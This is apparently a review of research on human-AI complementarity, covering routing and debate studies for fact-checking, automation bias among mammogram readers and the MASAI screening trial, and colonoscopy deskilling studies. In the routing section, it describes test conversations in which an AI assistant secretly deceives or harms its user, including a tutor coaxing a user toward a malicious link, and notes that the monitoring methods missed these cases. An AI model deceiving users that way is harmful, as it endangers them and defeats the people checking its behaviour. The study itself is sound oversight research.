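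Debate might work better if people can take part. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim, and people could question either one. The debates helped people assess the claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit for people. DeepMind's raters could only read the two cases, so their results are weak evidence about debates in which people take part.

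Raters still relied too much on the AI when offered a bonus for accuracy. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just significant. But with or without the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without help. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

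To combine evidence with routing, the team needed enough ratings for a majority vote on each sentence. They ran the evidence display again with 264 people, whose majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with routing brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to people without help.

Some of that two-point difference may come from practice. The 89.3% figure is based on first-wave raters, while people from all the earlier experiments could join the later run. The comparison between the ten groups is fairer because they worked at the same time and no one was in more than one group.

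### When the raters got better

In a third wave, Jain and colleagues ran four experiments with the same pool, each with about 471 people. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They were right on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The most leading display, which combined evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. In the second wave, it had made no significant difference to overall accuracy. A likely reason is that people who are more often right on their own lose more accuracy by deferring.

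Routing still beat both people and the AI. It scored 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. Even with the most leading display, it scored 88.9%, above the AI's 87.7%.

The benefit of assistance faded because people's unassisted accuracy rose until the AI's help added nothing. Deskilling would have done the opposite, lowering unassisted accuracy and making the AI's help look more valuable. Over the same period, the gain from routing to unassisted people grew from 1.6 points to 2.6. A study that tracked only the benefit of assistance would have recorded a decline while the combined system was improving.

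The third wave does not show that working with an AI builds skill. The team returned to the same pool of raters but did not report how individuals' scores changed over time. If weaker raters stopped signing up, average accuracy would rise even if no one learned anything. Raters who did improve may have learned elsewhere, since the pool also did fact-checking for other teams. They probably did not improve by remembering particular sentences, because each session covered only a few dozen of the 1,918.

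Majority votes are even harder to compare across waves, because they are usually more accurate when more people vote. The first wave had about 5.5 ratings per sentence and the third had 3.6. The paper also gives two accuracy figures for the first wave's majority vote, 80.6% and 84.7%. The third wave's was 85.8%, so the improvement could be about five points or only about one.

Shi and colleagues had the same problem when they studied similar help on safety tasks. On one set of questions, their unassisted groups had about seven ratings per question because of leftover early data, while their assisted groups had about three. This difference made assistance look harmful until they removed the extra ratings.

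In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real or fake, then discuss them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help. But when people judged new items alone straight after these conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0.

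That drop may not be a loss of skill, because people also judged items alone before each conversation, and Rani and colleagues found no significant change in those scores. People may have been tired after the conversations or still expecting help. They also had little reason to check the chatbot, since the researchers had already removed the items it misclassified. DeepMind's raters, by contrast, worked on sentences that the AI often got wrong, and they read repeated warnings about it.

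### Routing on a wider range of tasks

Jain later directed *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), which tested routing beyond fact-checking. He has since left DeepMind for Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former members of the DeepMind team founded to build better combinations of human and AI judges. According to its announcement, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, it has an initial grant of $11 million.

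The 2026 study used 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some asked for facts that people could look up, and others involved long stories, graduate-level science or logic puzzles. Three sets contained conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user or secretly doing something harmful. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers dropped one set from the routing tests because the AI scored over 98% on it. They chose the routing thresholds using 40% of the remaining questions and tested those thresholds on the other 952.

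The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. On 85 questions, or 8.9%, the majority vote was right and the AI was wrong. A perfect router would have used the people's answers to those 85 questions and scored 77.8%. The best real router scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone, and the study was too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

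The gain was four more right answers. The router sent only 9 of the 85 useful questions to people, so it must also have replaced about five of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. Three of the four extra right answers came from fact-search questions, which most closely match DeepMind's task.

Showing people the AI's top two answers to the questions it was least confident about helped mainly when the AI was right. The same was true of DeepMind's more leading displays. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

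People who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Most of the questions here had several options or required a written answer, so a person had to notice the error and then find the right answer. That made a high catch rate harder to reach than in DeepMind's task, where a sentence was either accurate or inaccurate and anyone who rejected a wrong verdict was automatically right.

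Shi and colleagues saw a much larger loss on 300 fact-search questions, where groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than groups without help. Sonnet wrote these answers without web search, so raters didn't get the kind of evidence that had helped DeepMind's raters. As in the study's other comparisons, differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

Dividing questions into parts had mixed results. The AI broke each question into smaller ones, left the uncertain parts to people and assembled a final answer. On 20 difficult fact-search questions, this method scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. But it failed on every deception question. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click a malicious link. The system divided the case into ten questions, all about gardening and none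 about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Why confidence missed the useful cases

A router needs to find questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right. Low AI confidence is a sign that the AI is wrong, but it is little help in predicting whether people are right. The table gives the AI's average confidence on the 952 test questions.

| Who was right | Number of questions | AI's average confidence |
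|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that people could not answer either, so sending those to people gains nothing. A higher threshold would send people more of the 85 questions where their help was useful, but also more of the 266 that only the AI got right. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have scored only 69.5%.

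People found the sentences DeepMind's AI was unsure about harder than the rest, but people's accuracy fell less than the AI's, so they were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. In the 2026 study, by contrast, people's majority vote was right on 35.2% of the AI's least confident test questions, slightly below the AI's own 37.7%. Even if a router had found every question where the AI was unsure, sending them to people would not have improved accuracy.

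Good calibration does not solve this. Suppose an AI is right on 69% of questions and reports 69% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a router cannot use its confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right. Routing needs *discrimination*, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues measured 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration did not necessarily improve discrimination.

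On the deception questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the figure was about 50% for all 39 methods the researchers tried for calculating confidence. This mattered especially because those questions made up 19% of the test set but 28 of the 85 cases where only people were right.

The content of a question might be a better guide than confidence to whether the person or the AI is right. In the same study, people did well on facts that took a single search, such as the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced, while the AI was better at linking several facts. People noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing out someone's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links.

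Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into written rules and asked a language model to use them to route new questions. Routing by the rules scored about five points higher than the AI alone on questions about detecting lies, but about seven points lower on questions about cultural knowledge. Across eight sets of questions, it averaged about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

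## Mammogram readers given wrong AI suggestions

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers control how often the AI is wrong, as they have with radiologists reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). These radiologists were trained for the task, unlike the online raters who checked Google's chatbot, but wrong AI output still misled them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, however, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

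### Twelve planted errors

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a score called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, groups scores of 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as a grey zone, and 4 and 5 as malignant. The score helps doctors decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis. A score that is too low may leave a cancer untreated, and one that is too high may lead to needless tests for a healthy woman.

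Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. No AI had produced them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which Sánchez says served to establish the system's credibility. The researchers planted 12 wrong scores among the next 40.

The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct score. The figures for experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

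| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions but also changed about 20% of the right ones to wrong answers. By the joint-accuracy formula, they would score about 62% on the 40 test mammograms, and the very experienced group would score about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would score 70%.

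The fall in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 80% to 20% reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without the AI, so the size of each effect is unknown. If, for example, an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have scored 60% of the mammograms correctly, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

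*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers judged the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Experience protected readers more here than in the mammogram experiment, though both studies had few very experienced readers.

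A radiologist who changes a score after seeing the AI's may have looked again and found something. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for such changes. The reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear causes. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

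Physicians may follow a person's wrong advice as readily as an AI's. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Readers can also make mistakes because the AI has marked nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

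On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median *sensitivity* (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This comparison is more informative than Dratsch and colleagues' because it includes the same readers' unaided results on the same scans.

On healthy scans that the AI had falsely marked, median *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Automation bias would have predicted a drop. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers flagged a harmless area without the AI. Only two did so with it, even though the AI had put three marks on the scan. The marks' low suspicion scores, 10% and 35%, may have reassured the readers.

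Readers flagged less with the AI than without it in both situations. Since they all did the unaided round first, they may have become more reluctant to flag anything. The study had no group that read the scans twice without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the fall from 71% to 39% the AI caused.

Eye tracking showed that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI had some effect (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI, or about one fewer in a half-minute reading. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain by itself why readers missed cancers, so some may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

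AI can also direct attention well. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better overall at telling the cancer cases from the rest when an AI helped them. The trade site DOTmed reports that with AI they spent more time on areas containing lesions, and that low AI scores seemed to reassure them and let them move on faster. If a low score is wrong, that reassurance can lead a reader to miss a cancer.

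### Physicians with AI training

In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested safeguards such as showing readers how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

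A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate than that of the physicians who saw unaltered suggestions.

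The course did not prevent wrong advice from misleading these physicians. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect. Both groups had the model's help, so the difference between them includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It assigned them at random to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported readings worked:

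1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only 7.2% received a 10, so most mammograms in the AI group had a single reader.
3. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, which the instructions said to do at the end of the reading.
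4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions told them to recall women with the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose the group, so differences in skill between radiologists are unlikely to explain the results.

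Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. The table combines these results with the earlier detection and workload figures from Hernström and colleagues.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
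| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Interval cancers* are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise their rate by more than 20%. It succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, which could easily be due to chance. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

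Sensitivity in this trial is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. It rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably otherwise have been detected more than two years later, or never.

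Finding a cancer years earlier may save a life, but screening can also lead to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more low-grade *in situ* cancers (early growths that have not invaded nearby tissue) than the standard group, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis directly, or deaths from breast cancer.

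### Why bias and benefit can coexist

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, once alone and once with an AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but it also led to a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as wrong advice overturning a correct judgment.

How often the AI is wrong may therefore explain much of the difference between laboratory and field results. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. If readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the cancers an AI misses, they need to gain more than 17 points on the other 26 to keep their overall sensitivity the same. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of 4 points would be enough.

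This calculation assumes that readers are equally easy to mislead when errors are rare, but they may become more trusting. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook changes in its performance after a software update. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases.

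The kind of error also matters. At MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists had found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, according to The Hospitalist. Most high scores were false alarms, so radiologists had good reason to question them. In the full trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite being instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, by contrast, first saw ten correct suggestions in a row.

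MASAI also used AI differently, to determine which mammograms got a second reader rather than to propose a BI-RADS score for a radiologist to accept or reject. The AI's marks appeared only after the radiologist had looked. Hernström and colleagues still wanted the risk scores to influence radiologists, which they called a "beneficial bias". They hoped low scores would discourage false alarms and high scores would make radiologists search harder.

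Cancer is rare in screening, so a low score is nearly always right. Including interval cancers, about 8 in 1,000 women in the AI group had cancer, compared with two thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' test set. Sorting also produced a small group of mammograms with a much higher cancer rate, about 72 per 1,000. That may have helped radiologists, since people tend to miss rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, noted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that less selective sorting would still leave cancer rare. Removing half the mammograms would at most double the cancer rate among the rest, from 0.4% to 0.8%.

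Second readers cannot explain why MASAI's radiologists coped with cancers that the AI scored low, because those mammograms had only one reader. AI also helped radiologists who had no second reader in AI-STREAM, a Korean study described in the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. They found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. Second readers may still have helped MASAI's radiologists reject false alarms among the high-risk mammograms.

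The evidence cannot separate the other explanations. MASAI introduced sorting, visible risk scores and marks together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Taib and colleagues' test set had both more AI errors and more cancers than ordinary screening. An experiment would need to vary one factor at a time to separate their effects. Laboratory readers also know that no patient depends on their answers, which may make them less careful.

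Comparisons between field studies do not settle whether radiologists should see the AI's output. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and so could not defer to it. Replacing one of two radiologists with the AI raised detection by about 4%, far less than MASAI's 29%. But in a retrospective analysis of NHS scans, using AI as an independent second reader raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 per 1,000 women, or about 24%, according to MedImaging. The studies differed in design and population, so the gaps between their results may have little to do with what radiologists could see.

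### Complementarity and vigilance over time

MASAI shows an improvement on standard reading, but it does not show complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

Radiologists removed many false alarms. If the AI had recalled every woman with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been 7.2% instead of 2.1%. A stricter cutoff would have recalled fewer women, but the trial did not test how many cancers the AI would then have found. ScreenTrustCAD gives some reason to take the comparison with AI alone seriously, since its AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

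MASAI also did not test whether radiologists' vigilance changes over years of working with AI. Recruitment lasted 20 months, and the benefit seemed to grow during that time. AI support increased detection by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. The increase could also be due to chance.

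Even a real increase would not show that radiologists stayed vigilant. Greater trust in the AI would help them find the cancers it flags, but it could also make them overlook more of the cancers it misses. Total detection could still rise if the AI missed few cancers. The die rolls also meant that radiologists regularly worked without AI, which may have protected their unassisted skills. A screening programme that used AI for every mammogram would not give them that practice.

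## Colonoscopists before, during and after AI detection

Colonoscopy studies have directly tested whether working with AI weakens doctors' performance without it. A Polish study found that experienced doctors detected fewer precancerous growths on their own after their clinics introduced AI. A later Norwegian trial withdrew the AI and found no significant change.

### What the AI does and how doctors are measured

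In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera into the large bowel and inspects its lining while drawing the camera back out. The main aim is to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. *Computer-aided detection* software analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp, a growth of any kind. The endoscopist judges whether each mark is right and still has to notice any growths the software leaves unmarked. The endoscopist also has to bring the whole lining into view, because the software can only analyse what the camera shows.

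The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers and deaths after colonoscopy. AI usually raises the rate in randomised trials. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it, mostly because endoscopists found more small adenomas. But the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

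Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the detection rate may predict cancer because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. If so, software that adds tiny adenomas to the count could raise the rate without making anyone more careful. The rate without AI is a better guide to how well the doctor searches unaided, and so to whether they would find what the software misses.

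### The fall in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

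The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

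Before the AI arrived, the colonoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues also compared the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) in the two periods. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between endoscopists, they found an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change.

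There was no such fall in detection of the more dangerous growths. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest change.

### What else changed that winter

Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 without it. However, the researchers adjusted for age using only two groups, under 60 and over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

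A larger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme for most of the year. This freed the centres to examine more people from their waiting lists, and they did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this could have affected the result. If the people on the waiting lists had fewer adenomas than other patients of the same age and sex, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors had not changed.

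The first period also fell mostly in autumn and the second in winter. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they chose a short window because such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That answers the worry about other changes in the doctors, but the patients may still have differed between the two periods.

Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so doctors could not have saved their easier patients for AI days. This makes the results from those days a useful check. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. In a randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%.

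Detection was low both on days with the AI and on days without it. Doctors who had merely come to depend on the AI should have done well when they had it. Either fewer adenomas among the new patients or doctors becoming less careful all the time could explain the result. Patients with at least one detected adenoma had 1.9 on average in both periods. This slightly favours a change in the patients, because careless searching would also miss some adenomas in people who have several, but the estimate is imprecise.

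Some of the fall may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the one that started highest, where it went from 39.7% to 27.6%. The two centres that started lowest fell by about one and four points. Similarly, the five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for the largest falls, and suggest as another that the weaker centres had less room to get worse. Without the highest-starting centre, the overall fall would be from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer statistically significant. (Leaving out the centre with the biggest fall is bound to shrink the effect, so this shows only how much the result owes to one place.)

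The researchers have become more cautious in public. They told The Hospitalist that a fall across several centres and most endoscopists "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025 the journal printed three letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

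### Taking the AI away in Norway

Mori also worked on the Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced and had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, while seven were inexperienced and had done between 100 and 1,000. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

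The researchers used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national quality registry already collects the polyp measure, which needs no laboratory report.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

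Inexperienced endoscopists found significantly more with the AI on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but experienced ones did not. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, similarly reports no significant gain in the overall detection rate but some benefit for junior endoscopists.

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after they removed the AI. It did not clearly last, but neither group became significantly worse than at the start. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for inexperienced endoscopists and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for experienced ones.

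The inexperienced group's detection rate was higher in the last phase (36.3%) than at the start (31.9%) mostly because the mix of endoscopists changed. The three of the seven with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and their share of the group's colonoscopies fell from 44% to 12%. The odds ratio of 1.03, which accounts for differences between endoscopists, shows almost no change.

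That odds ratio does not account for differences between patients. The inexperienced endoscopists' patients were older in the last phase than in the first (median age 61 versus 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% versus 26%). Endoscopists find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with the disease, so both changes would raise detection and could hide a small loss of skill. Ordinary learning could also hide such a loss, because this group's last-phase colonoscopies took place on average about 17 months after its first-phase ones. The evidence that AI does not deskill trainees is therefore weaker than the evidence about experienced doctors, who did over 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase.

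### Whether the two studies conflict

The table compares the parts of the two studies that bear on work without AI.

| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Later measurement | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on other days | After the AI had gone |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, as the endoscopist judged it |
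| Average colonoscopies with AI per endoscopist | At least 39 | 181 (experienced), 93 (inexperienced) |
| Odds ratio, later against earlier | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) experienced, 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) inexperienced |

The Polish and Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible. Their confidence intervals overlap, and a rough test suggests that a gap this large between the two odds ratios would occur about 7% of the time if the true effect were the same in both countries. But a lasting loss as large as the Polish one fits poorly with the Norwegian figures. Detection among Norway's experienced endoscopists fell by 1.1 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 2.7, so a lasting loss of three or four points would still fit.

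The Norwegians did more colonoscopies with AI, so the amount of exposure cannot explain why only the Polish doctors got worse, but the timing might. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary, appearing while doctors regularly use AI and fading once it is gone. In that case, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened in Poland. A doctor who searches less keenly one day because the AI will be back the next has changed a habit, but may still have the skill. If doctors recovered within a few dozen procedures, the Norwegian averages would not show a brief dip after the AI was removed.

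The choice of measure could matter too. If the Polish doctors mainly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, the Norwegian measure would not have shown the same loss. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. But the Norwegian measure includes *serrated lesions*, flatter growths that can also become cancerous, and the Polish study left most of these out. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed with one of the letters that AI might weaken detection of these lesions even more, because they take more effort to see.

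### Other tests without AI

Endoscopists at a Japanese centre who alternated between working with and without AI did not get worse at detecting adenomas without it. A decline should have appeared there if regular use of AI makes doctors worse on AI-free days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed the centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched so that the two groups of patients were similar. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve without it, and the others showed no significant change.

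This study is the best evidence against the idea that alternating with AI necessarily harms unassisted work. Its weakness is the opposite of the Polish study's, because ordinary learning over three years could have made up for any loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, warns of possible bias because developers of the AI system were on the research team.

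Henry and East point out that in the Japanese data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for the AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. The study did not assign patients at random, so either explanation is possible. Such distraction would be a failure of checking while the AI is running, so a test of unassisted skill would not detect it.

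A Canadian study looked at a different skill, judging by eye what type of polyp the camera shows. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,855 polyps that 30 endoscopists had classified over more than four years. The odds of a correct answer rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Despite the title, this isn't good evidence that the AI taught the doctors anything they could use alone. It isn't good evidence on deskilling either, because the unassisted cases include work by 12 endoscopists who never used the AI.

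For trainees, the question is partly whether they develop skills at all, which is a separate problem from losing them. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six people.

Outside medicine, older automation offers a clearer case of lost skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated accounting system that did not involve AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks it had done for them. Endoscopists who use AI still steer the camera and inspect the bowel themselves, so they keep practising most of the skill. None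 of the colonoscopy studies lasted even half as long as the accountants had used their system.

### Less active searching

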